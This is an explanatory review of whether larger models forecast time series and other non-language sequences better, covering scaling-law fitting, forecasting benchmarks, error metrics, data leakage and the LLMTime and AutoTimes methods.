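# Do bigger models predict better outside text? Scaling laws for time series and other non-language sequences

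## What is being asked, and of which data

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Larger language models do this better than smaller ones, and the gain follows a curve regular enough that developers can estimate a large model's error before training it. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. Many other kinds of data are sequences, such as hourly electricity use, readings from road sensors and weather stations, the amino acids of a protein, and a customer's purchases. A sequence of numbers recorded over time is a time series, and forecasting one looks like the same task as continuing a sentence. Published results conflict on whether larger models bring the same kind of gain outside text, partly because researchers asked different questions and used different data.

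### The formula and its origin in text

In its simplest form a scaling law reads

error = E + A / N^a

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and is the usual measure of model size. A is a constant. The scaling exponent a sets how fast the error falls, since multiplying N by ten divides the term A/N^a by 10^a. E is the irreducible error, which would remain however large the model grew because the sequence is partly unpredictable. On logarithmic axes, a plot of the error minus E against N is close to a straight line, though no theorem guarantees this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental settings.

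The formula became well known through work on text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that came next. The loss fell in proportion to N^-0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied it by 0.95. They fitted no floor E, though they noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. They also concluded that a developer with more computing power should use most of it on a larger model. With ten times the computation, the model should have about 5.5 times the parameters and train on only 1.8 times the text.

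Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula with a second penalty, B/D^β, for the finite number D of training tokens. They found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had used the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model, which made training on less data look less effective than it is. Hoffmann's team then tested their rule with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and the same computing budget, on a large range of tasks.

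Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their refit raised E, the floor on the loss, from 1.69 to 1.82. With their constants (A = 482, exponent 0.348) and unlimited data, a model with one billion parameters would have a loss of 2.17, one with ten billion 1.98, and one with a hundred billion 1.89. Each tenfold increase removes 55% of the loss above the floor, but total loss falls by only 9% and then 4.5%. The correction to E is more than half the reduction in loss from one to ten billion parameters. The estimate of the floor changed this much even with hundreds of training runs, and a forecasting study with four or five model sizes has far less data for estimating it.

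The floor, E, also affects how exponents compare across papers. Without subtracting E, the refitted curve has a slope of about 0.11 near 100 million parameters and about 0.06 near one billion. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 falls between the two. So an exponent of 0.35 in one paper and 0.08 in another may describe much the same behaviour.

### Three questions

Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that one of their formulas might hold for other generative tasks. At least three experiments could check this, and they test different things.

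One way to test this is to give the same electricity readings to language models of several sizes, all trained on text, and see whether the larger ones forecast better. A gain would suggest that something learned from text carries over to numbers, and that more of it carries over in larger models. There is some reason to expect a gain, because Kaplan and colleagues found that models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text by a roughly constant amount, but improved on them in step with their results on familiar text. However, electricity readings differ from web pages much more than books or Wikipedia do.

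Another kind of experiment trains networks of several sizes only on numbers, with no text. Edwards, Alvey and colleagues (2024) ran one for *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models* and pointed out that the results for language and images do not guarantee a scaling law for time series. The outcome matters to anyone deciding whether to build a bigger forecasting model, but it doesn't show whether training on text helps.

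Other sequences are neither prose nor ordinary numerical series, such as genomes, proteins, images cut into strips, or maps of the atmosphere. The amount of available data and the degree of randomness vary from one kind of sequence to another, so a clean scaling law for proteins is weak evidence about how models of road traffic scale.

People easily confuse these three because they can all use the transformer, a network design in which each element of the input can draw on the others, and because "bigger models predict better" would be a fair headline for a positive result in any of them. But a company that shows its largest number-trained forecaster beating its smallest has not shown that chatbots get better at forecasting as they grow.

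### From a series to model input

Text is already divided into words. A series of real numbers has no canonical token, as Chen and Wang (2026) note in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, so the modeler has to choose one.

The most literal choice is to write the numbers out as digits. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called LLMTime. The method fixes the precision, drops the decimal point, which is then redundant, and separates time steps with commas. At two decimal places, the values 0.123, 1.23, 12.3 and 123.0 become "1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0 , 1 2 3 0 0". The spaces between digits matter for GPT-3 because its tokenizer would otherwise break 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can then change all the pieces. LLaMA-2 already splits numbers into digits, and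 the spaces make its forecasts worse. To get a forecast, LLMTime has the model continue the string about 20 times and takes the median at each time step.

Writing a time series as digits uses many tokens. Gruver and colleagues did not run GPT-3 on one group of benchmark datasets because of the price of the queries, and *KairosVL* (2026) reports prohibitive token use for just a few hours of readings taken every half minute.

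Most recent forecasters use patches instead. A patch is a short run of consecutive values that the model treats as one unit. In *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) argued that a single time step lacks the meaning a word has, but a run of steps at least has a shape. Their model, PatchTST, takes a history length (the number of past steps the model receives) of 512 and cuts it into 64 patches of 16 values, with a new patch starting every 8 steps. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the transformer then works as it would on text. Because a transformer compares every unit with every other, using 64 units instead of 512 cuts the comparisons from about 262,000 to about 4,100. On road-traffic data with a history of 336 steps, patches cut training time from 10,040 seconds to 464 and also lowered the error.

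A compromise between the two is to sort rescaled values into a fixed set of numerical bins and treat each bin as a word. The original Chronos model does this, but it loses some precision because all values in a bin get the same token.

### Two kinds of forecaster

A language-model forecaster is built on a model that was first trained on text. LLMTime is the simplest case because it leaves the text model unchanged. More often, researchers attach new parts. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) describes three popular designs. OneFitsAll passes patches through a new input layer into GPT-2, keeps most of GPT-2 frozen, and produces the forecast with a new output layer. Time-LLM keeps LLaMA entirely frozen and trains a component that expresses each patch in terms of the model's word vectors. CALF treats each variable's whole history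 as a token and trains a small add-on inside GPT-2. All three train their new parts on the dataset they will forecast.

Developers train a time-series foundation model from scratch on a large collection of time series, without any text. They then apply it to new series, usually zero-shot, meaning without training it on the new dataset. Toto 1.0, which Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) introduced in *This Time is Different*, is a typical example. It has 151 million parameters, takes up to 4,096 past values in patches of 64, and was trained to predict the next patch across 2.36 trillion data points. It outputs a probability distribution over future values.

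"Zero-shot" has a narrower meaning for time series than for language. A language model can take on a new type of task from a description, while a time-series foundation model, as *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) observes, performs the single task of forecasting on series that are new to it. Comparisons between models also need some care, since one may have trained on a dataset that the other forecasts zero-shot.

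### The standard datasets

Much of the dispute rests on a few public files. The sizes below are those that Tan and colleagues list.

| Dataset | What it records | Series | Interval | Time steps | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Load and oil temperature of electricity transformers in China | 7 each | 1 hour | 17,420 | 2016–2018 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same quantities, more finely sampled | 7 each | 15 minutes | 69,680 | 2016–2018 |
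| Electricity | Consumption of individual customers | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 | 2012–2014 |
| Traffic | Occupancy of San Francisco Bay Area freeways, by road sensor | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 | 2015–2016 |
| Weather | Temperature, humidity, air pressure and other indicators | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 | 2020 |

Weather comes from a single station in Jena, Germany, according to *Decomposing the Time Series Forecasting Pipeline* (2025). (The prose of Tan and colleagues describes 1,600 American sites, but their own table gives the 21 indicators of the Jena file.)

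Together, these files hold only about 26 million numbers, and Chinchilla trained on more than 50,000 times as many tokens. Many of the numbers are near-duplicates, since hundreds of road sensors in one region record the same rush hours. Researchers usually train on the first 70% of a file, tune on the next 10% and test on the last 20% (for ETT the split is 60/20/20). The Weather test period is about ten weeks at the end of 2020, so models are ranked on how well they predict one autumn and early winter in one town.

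The horizon is the number of future steps to forecast, usually 96, 192, 336 or 720, whatever the data. A horizon of 720 steps covers a month of hourly traffic data but five days of weather data recorded every ten minutes. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's TIME* that using the same horizon for every dataset ignores what people need to know in practice. They also report outliers and missing values that nobody had cleaned.

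### Newer benchmarks

Four larger collections now carry much of the evidence.

- GIFT-Eval, by Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) at Salesforce, has 23 datasets with 144,000 series and 177 million data points, arranged into 97 combinations of dataset, sampling rate and horizon. It comes with a separate training collection of roughly 230 billion points, chosen to avoid leakage (the presence of test data, or close relatives of it, in a model's training data).
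- fev-bench, by Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), most of them at Amazon when they did the work, has 100 tasks. In 46 of them the forecaster may also use outside information such as prices or promotions.
- BOOM comes from Cohen and colleagues at the monitoring company Datadog. It holds 350 million observations in 2,807 series, all of them measurements of running computer systems such as memory use and error rates.
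- TIME, by Qiao and colleagues, has 98 tasks on 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, with horizons set to suit each application.

*Toto 2.0* (2026) notes that TIME deliberately leaves out ETTh1, Electricity, Traffic and Weather, because those files have circulated in training collections for years.

Models trained on numbers lead these rankings. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0 held the top places on fev-bench in September 2026. The TabPFN-3.5 model, which is built for ordinary tables and had no fine-tuning on time series, ranked sixth of 29.

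### How to score a forecast

Suppose a meter reports an office's electricity use four times a day, and a model forecasts today's readings.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before yesterday | 22 | 28 | 46 | 30 |
| Yesterday | 20 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Model's forecast for today | 20 | 32 | 46 | 32 |
| Today | 21 | 33 | 50 | 32 |

The model's forecasts miss by 1, 1, 4 and 0. Its mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of those errors, 1.5. Its mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares (1, 1, 16 and 0), 4.5.

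The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, which here is yesterday. It misses by 1, 3, 0 and 2, so its MAE is also 1.5, but its MSE is 3.5. The two forecasts tie on MAE, but the seasonal naive forecast has the lower MSE because squaring gives more weight to the model's one large miss. Two papers can therefore rank the same pair of models differently just because they use different error measures.

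Neither number is very useful for comparing results across datasets, since one series may be in kilowatt-hours and another in degrees. MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, divides the MAE by the seasonal naive forecast's average error on past data. The readings changed by 2, 2, 4 and 0 from the day before yesterday to yesterday, an average of 2, so the model's MASE is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model can score below 1 without beating the naive forecast, which also scores 0.75 here because the divisor comes from past data and today was easier to predict. Benchmarks often avoid this problem by dividing each model's score by the naive forecast's score on the same test period.

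CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, measures the error of forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of values. It compares the forecast's cumulative probability at every possible value with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value, and adds up the squared gaps. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the absolute error, so predicting exactly 46 for today's third reading, when the truth is 50, scores 4. A forecast that gives even chances to 46 and 54 scores 2. Lower scores are better, so CRPS here favors the forecast that expresses uncertainty. Several leaderboards use quantile losses, which are closely related to CRPS.

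Chen and Wang compiled GIFT-Eval results from July 2026 using one such loss, scaled so that the seasonal naive forecast scores 1. The classical method Auto-ARIMA scored 0.912, the best neural baseline in their selection 0.816, and Chronos-2 0.485. The gap between kinds of model is large, but it does not isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in design and training data.

A forecast can also score well on average and still be useless. Qiao and colleagues show a case in which TimesFM 2.5 missed the spikes that were a series' main feature but still scored a respectable MASE of 0.662.

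### Why numbers may behave differently from text

The most obvious difference between text and time series is the scale of the values. A word means roughly the same thing in a newspaper as in a novel, but the number 30 can't be interpreted without knowing which series it belongs to. Cohen and colleagues cite logs from a cloud service whose values span nine orders of magnitude. Forecasters commonly rescale each history before giving it to the model, which helps but can discard information about the level.

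Sampling rates vary as widely. Series in GIFT-Eval range from one reading every ten seconds to one a year. Traffic is recorded hourly and Weather every ten minutes, so a daily cycle takes 24 steps in Traffic and 144 in Weather. A 16-value patch covers 16 hours of Traffic but less than three hours of Weather. A model trained on a mixture of datasets has to infer from the history how much time each step covers.

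Opinions differ more on the amount of data. *Position* (2026), a paper against general-purpose forecasting models, argues that good time-series data is scarce compared with the trillions of tokens of text, and that sampling more often within a fixed period adds little information. It concludes that forecasting cannot rely on scaling laws. The point about sampling seems right for any one system, since reading a thermometer every second for one winter does not provide data on a second winter, but it looks too strong as a claim about the whole field. Toto's training collection contains 1.59 trillion points that are neither repeated nor synthetic, many of them from Datadog's monitoring of its own systems, so developers can evidently gather many series in parallel.

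Limited coverage is a stronger objection. *There is No "apple" in Timeseries* (2025) argues that text and images on the web touch nearly every concept people care about, while the available time series cover only what someone happened to record. A trillion readings from servers may teach a model very little about influenza. Only experiments can settle how much the number of data points matters compared with their variety.

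The last factor is noise. Gruver and colleagues note that weather and financial series contain only a tiny fraction of the information that determines what happens next, so accurate point forecasts are often close to impossible. The irreducible error, E in the formula, is therefore large. Suppose a tenfold larger model removes 55% of the reducible error, as in the refitted law for text. If half of a series' error is reducible, the total error falls by about 27%. If only a tenth is reducible, the total falls by 5.5%, even though the exponent is the same.

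## How a model-size sweep is run and what can spoil it

The basic experiment is a size sweep, in which researchers train models of several sizes on the same task and measure how the error changes. On a noisy series, a model ten times larger may lower total error by only a few percent. Poor tuning, or test data that leaked into training, can change a result by more than that. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides the work into four stages: designing the models, training them, measuring their error and fitting a curve. Papers often don't describe every stage fully. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers, most of them on language, and found that only 28 describe how they fitted the curve and only 17 supply the scores or trained models needed to repeat the fit.

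### Choosing and counting the sizes

The sizes should span a wide range, because a curve that looks straight over a factor of ten may bend over a factor of a thousand. For forecasting, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers over an unusually wide range, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, in *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*. In the surveyed papers that report it, the number of data points used to fit the curve ranges from four to several hundred and is usually below 50.

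Researchers count parameters in several ways, and the choice can change the fitted exponent. Yao and colleagues leave out the input layer, which turns patches into vectors, and the output layer, which turns vectors into forecasts. The parameters they count number roughly 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the vectors inside the model. The omitted layers have 544 × width. A hypothetical model with one layer and a width of 16 would have 3,072 counted parameters and 8,704 uncounted ones. In a model with 8 layers and a width of 1,024, the uncounted share would be below 1%. From the first model to the second, the counted size grows about 33,000-fold but the total size only 8,600-fold, so the same fall in error would give an exponent about 15% higher if all parameters were counted.

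In text models the input layer is a large table of word vectors, and counting it towards model size can change a sweep's conclusion. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports an experiment with two-layer transformers. When the table is counted, the best use of a growing computing budget is to increase model size and data almost equally, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. When it is left out, the best model size grows as the 0.74 power of computation and the data as the 0.39 power, close to the older advice of Kaplan and colleagues. Much of the disagreement between the two groups may therefore come from how they defined N.

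A language-model forecaster such as Time-LLM, which keeps its text model frozen, can have far more total parameters than trainable ones. The total count is the relevant one for testing whether a larger text model helps. However, the added parts usually grow too, because they have to match the larger text model's wider vectors. Some of a gain could therefore come from the extra trained parameters, so a careful study gives both counts.

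A mixture-of-experts model has both a total and an active parameter count, because only part of the network runs on each input. According to *Toto 2.0*, the forecaster Timer-S1 has 8.3 billion parameters in total, of which only 750 million are active. The active count is a better guide to the computation per forecast, and the total is a better guide to how much the model can store. On a plot against model size, Timer-S1's position differs by a factor of 11 depending on which count is used.

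### What to hold fixed, and what to tune

A controlled sweep varies only the model's size. Yao and colleagues, for example, trained every model in their size comparison on the same data, about 17 billion time points from 39 datasets, with the same batch size and schedule.

Training data is hard to hold fixed across model sizes. Giving every model the same number of training steps can understate the benefit of size, because the small models may have finished learning while the large ones are still improving. Training each model until its error stops falling avoids this, but the larger models then tend to receive more data. The five sizes of *Toto 2.0* share a recipe, but the two smallest were trained on 3.40 trillion points and the others on 5.04 trillion. Either choice is defensible if the researchers state it. History length should also stay the same, because if it changes along with model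 size, nobody can separate the two effects.

Researchers who study language-model forecasters can rarely afford to train the text models themselves. Their cleanest option is a family such as Pythia, whose text models differ in size but were all trained on 300 billion tokens from the same dataset.

Some settings, such as the learning rate, should change with model size. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and *Toto 2.0* notes that its best value can shift tenfold between narrow and wide models. Yao and colleagues report a single peak rate, 0.001, for models that differ in size by a factor of 100,000. If that rate was too high for the largest models, it raised their errors and flattened the curve for a reason unrelated to size. Tuning each size separately fixes this but takes considerable computation. Other techniques tune a small model and carry its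 settings over to larger ones.

### Measuring the error

Models of all sizes should forecast the same stretches of the same series. To combine tasks into one score, Qiao and colleagues divide a model's error on each task by the error of the seasonal naive forecast, then take the geometric mean of these ratios. A model with half the naive error on one task and twice the naive error on another then scores 1, where an ordinary average would give 1.25.

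The choice of test sets can change which model looks best. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* cites a finding by Roque and colleagues (2025) that by picking four test sets, someone could make any one of 46% of the models in a comparison look like the best.

The choice of when to measure a model can also bias a sweep, though less obviously. Yao and colleagues tested each model on a random tenth of the test data every 1,000 training steps and used the lowest reading to compare sizes. The lowest of about a hundred noisy readings is too optimistic, especially for the models with the noisiest readings. They also kept only series whose signal was at least 100 times as strong as the noise (20 decibels). Their results on held-back parts of that collection therefore describe unusually predictable data, where increasing model size can reduce error more.

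### Fitting the curve

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the true relation between error and size is

error = 0.15 + 0.05 × (N / 10 million)^-0.3

The error floor is 0.15, and the smallest model, with 10 million parameters, has an error of 0.200. Suppose also that a researcher trains only the first three sizes in the table and fits a straight line to their errors on logarithmic axes.

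| Parameters | True error | Reduction from previous size | Straight line through the first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.200 | – | 0.198 |
| 100 million | 0.175 | 12% | 0.179 |
| 1 billion | 0.163 | 7% | 0.161 |
| 10 billion | 0.156 | 4% | 0.145 |
| 100 billion | 0.153 | 2% | 0.131 |

The line fits all three data points to within about 2%. But it implies that every tenfold increase in model size removes about 10% of the error indefinitely, when the true gains are 12%, 7%, 4% and 2%, so anyone who extended it would expect far too much from the next model. At 10 billion parameters it predicts an error of 0.145, which is below the floor and so impossible for a model of any size. Its exponent is 0.045 instead of the true 0.3, which on its own would suggest that size hardly affects the error.

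The same thing happens with real models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fits the errors of six Pythia models with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and makes the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. Yao and colleagues fit a power law with no floor. This is especially awkward for their main loss, the negative log-likelihood of a continuous value, because it has no natural zero. Measuring the same series in different units adds a constant to the loss, which changes the exponent of a power law fitted without a floor.

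Adding a floor gives the formula three unknowns, so it will always fit measurements from three sizes perfectly, even if one is inaccurate. In the invented example, the two smallest models have errors of 0.200 and 0.175. Suppose the third model's true error is 0.163, but the measurement is off by 0.002 in either direction. A measurement of 0.165 gives a floor of 0.158 and an exponent of 0.40, while 0.161 gives a floor of 0.143 and an exponent of 0.25. An error of just over 1% in one measurement therefore moves the estimated floor by about 5%.

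More data points help less than one might hope. Mlodozeniec and Frei studied the usual five-parameter formula, which has separate terms for model size and data. The standard procedure searches from many initial guesses and keeps the best fit. On four sets of published language-model results, that fit had a fitting loss 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. They then extended other curves that fitted the results at least as well to 300 times the largest training budget. The most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in the computation needed to reach a given loss.

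A better search would narrow those ranges but wouldn't remove the problem. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves with fitting losses within 1% of the best possible, yet their predictions of the computation required differed by a factor of 74.6. They recommend reporting the whole range of predictions from near-optimal fits.

 Researchers can fit the curve without the largest model and check how well it predicts that model's error.

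### The spread over random seeds

A random seed determines a network's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in the seed end with different errors, so a gain from size means little unless it exceeds this difference. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, trained two small forecasters with three seeds each. The errors typically varied by 0.2% for DLinear, a simple linear model, and by 0.5% for PatchTST. With spreads that small, the 4% step in the invented example would be clearly visible, but a half-percent difference between neighboring sizes would not. Large models may vary more or less than these two, and few developers can afford to train their largest model three times.

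### Comparing released models

Downloading existing models and plotting their errors against their sizes takes less compute than training a sweep, but released models differ in much besides size. TimesFM had 200 million parameters in version 1.0, 500 million in 2.0 and 200 million again in 2.5, and Qiao and colleagues found that version 2.5 forecast better than both predecessors. Moirai also improved while shrinking from 91 million parameters to 11 million. These results don't show that shrinking a model helps, because the developers also changed the design between versions.

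Dai and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of this kind. They tested 21 released models on 23 combinations of dataset and sampling rate, counted active parameters, and varied history length and horizon. Their fitted formula misses the averaged results by about 10% on average. That error is about as large as the improvement from the first tenfold increase in model size in the invented example, so the formula is better evidence of a general tendency than of what would happen if a developer enlarged a particular model.

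### Ranks and errors

Many leaderboards order models by average rank. On each task, the model with the lowest error gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, and the leaderboard averages each model's ranks over all tasks. The result depends on which other models are included.

Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, so A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. Then two more models enter. They finish behind both A and B on the three tasks A wins, and behind B but ahead of A on the other two. B's average rank is still 1.6, but A's is now 2.2, so B leads even though neither model's forecasts have changed.

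*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) showed that significance tests based on average ranks have the same defect. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) gives a real example from time-series classification, where replacing one of the other classifiers in the comparison moved DrCIF ahead of InceptionTime and made the difference between them statistically significant.

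Ranks also discard the size of a gain. If each of five models in a family has an error 0.1% lower than the next smaller one on every task, their ranks among themselves run from 5 to 1, while the error falls by only 0.4% in total. A chart of rank against parameter count, like the opening figure of *Toto 2.0*, can therefore make small gains look large.

A skill score avoids both problems. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) defines it as the average relative reduction in error against a fixed baseline, so adding or removing other models doesn't change it. The benchmark also reports an average win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, which does depend on which models are included. Shchur and colleagues report skill scores and win rates for each pair of models in fev-bench, with 95% confidence intervals.

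### Leakage

If test series leak into the training data, the results can look like a scaling law even when larger models are no better on new series. Larger models can memorize more of their training data, so error on the leaked series may fall as models grow.

Old public datasets ended up in training collections because each team chose its own mix of data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* traces 401 datasets through 22 published models and finds that all but 6% were used to train or fine-tune at least one of the models. Australian Electricity Demand, for example, was training data for Lag-Llama and Timer but a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM. Copies are hard to recognize, too. The Electricity dataset also circulates as "ECL", and Elecdemand is part of the Australian data divided by 1,000. In documented cases, leakage improved test scores by more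 than 50%, though few such measurements exist so far.

In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the documented training sources of six models with 137 datasets. The overlap was 8.8% for TimesFM 2.0, 13.9% for both Chronos and TiRex, 85.4% for both Kairos and Moirai 2, and 96.4% for the first Moirai. The highest figures are less concerning than they look because the 137 datasets include the GIFT-Eval training collection, which is intended for training.

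Developers don't always document their sources, so the team also tried to detect leakage from a model's behavior. Low error alone proves little, since a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast without having seen it. They instead fine-tuned each model briefly on the suspect dataset, expecting a model that had already trained on the data to improve quickly while its parameters barely changed. They compared the results with those from models that had never trained on time series. The best version of the test reached a balanced accuracy of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50, so a result showing no leakage is only weak evidence that there was none.

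Leakage can also occur when the test series is absent from training. Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) forecast metro ridership in Madrid with a model trained only on bus, road and train ridership. The mean absolute error was 248 when those series ran through the test period and 439 when they stopped before it. *Rethinking Evaluation* describes a harder test, in which a small transformer forecast the S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. Training data from seven other stock indices either stopped in December 2019 or ran through 2020. The model with the later data did better during the crash in eight runs out of ten, with an average error of about 190 instead of 217, but the advantage disappeared after the start of May. Those seven indices were among 484 training series, so even a little overlapping data can help.

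In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that a language model's training data may also include the outcomes it must predict in a benchmark. A larger model could then score better because it has memorized more of those outcomes.

### How TIME tries to avoid leakage

Qiao and colleagues collected the fresh datasets for TIME from government portals, industrial and academic partners, open repositories and forecasting competitions. Software then repaired timestamps, replaced extreme outliers, and flagged series that were nearly constant, nearly duplicates of others, or statistically indistinguishable from random noise. People reviewed the flagged series with help from a language model and decided which to keep. For example, series of car park occupancy that move together might be redundant, but economic indicators belong together even when they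 are closely correlated.

The Singapore car parks have a reading every 15 minutes, and their forecast horizons are four hours, a day and a week. Filtering out pure noise makes sense for a benchmark, but it raises the share of error that a better model could remove, so gains from size may look larger on TIME than on unfiltered data.

"Fresh" here means only that earlier benchmarks had not used the data. Some of the ocean measurements date from 2020 to 2024, and one set of cloud-computing records dates from 2019, so a model could have trained on related series from the same years, as in the Madrid experiment. *Rethinking Evaluation* proposes the stricter rule that every test observation must be later than the last training observation of every model compared.

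Li, Xie and colleagues ran their detector on TIME and judged 97.3% of the model-dataset pairs clean. They had assumed that TIME was clean, so the figure mainly shows that the detector rarely gives false positives. The check also wasn't independent, because Chenghao Liu is an author of both papers. Two of TIME's authors work for Datadog, which develops Toto, one of the models tested, and the paper discloses this. TIME is still a safer test than Electricity or Traffic.

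Rankings on TIME also depend on whether the average gives equal weight to each task or to each individual variable. Qiao and colleagues leave open which is right.

### A checklist for judging a sweep

- Do the models differ only in size, or also in design, training data and history length?
- Does the parameter count cover total, trainable or active parameters, and does it include the input and output layers?
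- Did the researchers tune each size, or show that one setting suits them all?
- Does the fitted curve have a floor, and are there enough sizes to estimate it?
- Is the gain from one size to the next larger than the spread over random seeds?
- If the results are ranks, what are the errors relative to a fixed baseline?
- Do the test data come from after the training period of every model?

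## The case that larger language models forecast numbers better

One view is that language models learn to forecast as a by-product of learning to write. Text is full of patterns that a model has to continue, such as repeated phrases, numbered lists, tables and sums. If training on text teaches a network to continue patterns in general, a better language model should also be a better forecaster. People who need forecasts would then benefit from every improvement in language models without training a model themselves.

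### Why text might teach forecasting

Gruver and colleagues, who developed LLMTime, set out the argument in most detail. Countless rules can produce the same opening numbers, and most of them would forecast badly. They argue that training on text makes a model give higher probability to continuations that follow a simple rule, and that the simple rules found in text overlap with those found in time series. Language models tend to repeat themselves, which helps them forecast seasonal series. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, for example, the likely next value is 1.0, which a model can predict without arithmetic. A model that has learned to add can also continue a trend such as 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4 by adding another 1.4.

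One test of the preference for simple rules used noisy values of x + cos(x). A separate program fit formulas of increasing complexity to the first 70% of the series, and GPT-3 gave the highest probability to continuations from formulas that balanced a good fit against simplicity. When a series combined several patterns, GPT-3 continued it correctly only some of the time. GPT-4 did so more consistently, as the theory would predict for a more capable model.

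Writing out digits also lets a model represent probability distributions of almost any shape. Suppose the next reading has two digits and comes from a machine that is either idle or busy. The model can give the first digit an even chance of being 2 or 7 and spread the second over all ten values, so the forecast has one peak in the twenties and another in the seventies. A single bell curve centred near 50 would put much of its probability where no readings fall.

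### LLMTime with better and worse language models

With no training on time series, LLMTime had the best or second-best MAE on each of three benchmark collections when using GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 70B. On the collection that includes Electricity, Traffic and Weather, it was the best method on some files and the worst on others. Gruver and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 might have memorized the answers by testing it on three series recorded after its training data ended: road traffic in Istanbul, the share price of the chipmaker TSMC, and Turkish power demand. GPT-3 matched or beat the comparison methods on all three. Each test covered only 30 values, so the results are better evidence against memorization than evidence of accuracy.

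To test whether better models forecast better, they ran 11 base models (models trained only to continue text) from the GPT-3, LLaMA and LLaMA-2 families on eight series. They plotted each model's forecasting error against its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Models with higher scores generally had lower error.

Larger models in a family usually do better on MMLU, so this fits the idea that size helps. But the plot compares forecasting error with MMLU scores, not parameter counts, and the three families differ in training data as well as size. The plot is therefore more direct evidence that forecasting improves with a language model's ability than that it improves with size. This distinction also matters in most of the later experiments.

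GPT-4 was the exception. It was well ahead of GPT-3 and LLaMA on language tasks, but its CRPS on the same eight series was clearly worse than GPT-3's. Gruver and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that GPT-4 splits numbers into pieces differently, and putting spaces between digits did not work for it. The second is that OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly and can damage calibration, the match between the probabilities a model gives and how often things happen. The chat versions of LLaMA-2 also typically forecast worse than base models of the same size, though the larger chat versions still tended to do better than the smaller ones.

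The comparison was also somewhat unfair to GPT-4. The researchers chose GPT-3's scaling and precision settings separately for each dataset, using the probabilities it assigned to past values. OpenAI did not make those probabilities available for GPT-4, so the researchers used the same GPT-4 settings for every dataset. The result suggests that number formatting and chat training can outweigh a large gain in general ability, but it provides little evidence about the effect of size.

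### How AutoTimes works

Because digits use so many tokens, only about 300 past values fitted into the model's input in the LLMTime experiments. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *AutoTimes*, skip the digits and pass patches of numbers straight into the inner layers of a language model. Their method handles each variable separately and works as follows:

1. It cuts the last 672 values into seven patches of 96.
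2. A small trained layer turns each patch into a vector as wide as the ones the language model uses for words (768 numbers for GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA-7B).
3. The language model reads the start and end time of each patch as text, such as a date and an hour. The method adds the resulting vector to the patch's own vector.
4. The seven combined vectors pass through the language model's layers, which stay frozen.
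5. A second small trained layer turns each output vector into a forecast of the next 96 values.

During training, the method compares the forecast made at each position with the patch that came next, and adjusts only the two small layers. One trained forecaster covers every horizon, because to forecast further than 96 steps it adds its own forecast to the history and repeats the process. A horizon of 720 steps takes eight rounds.

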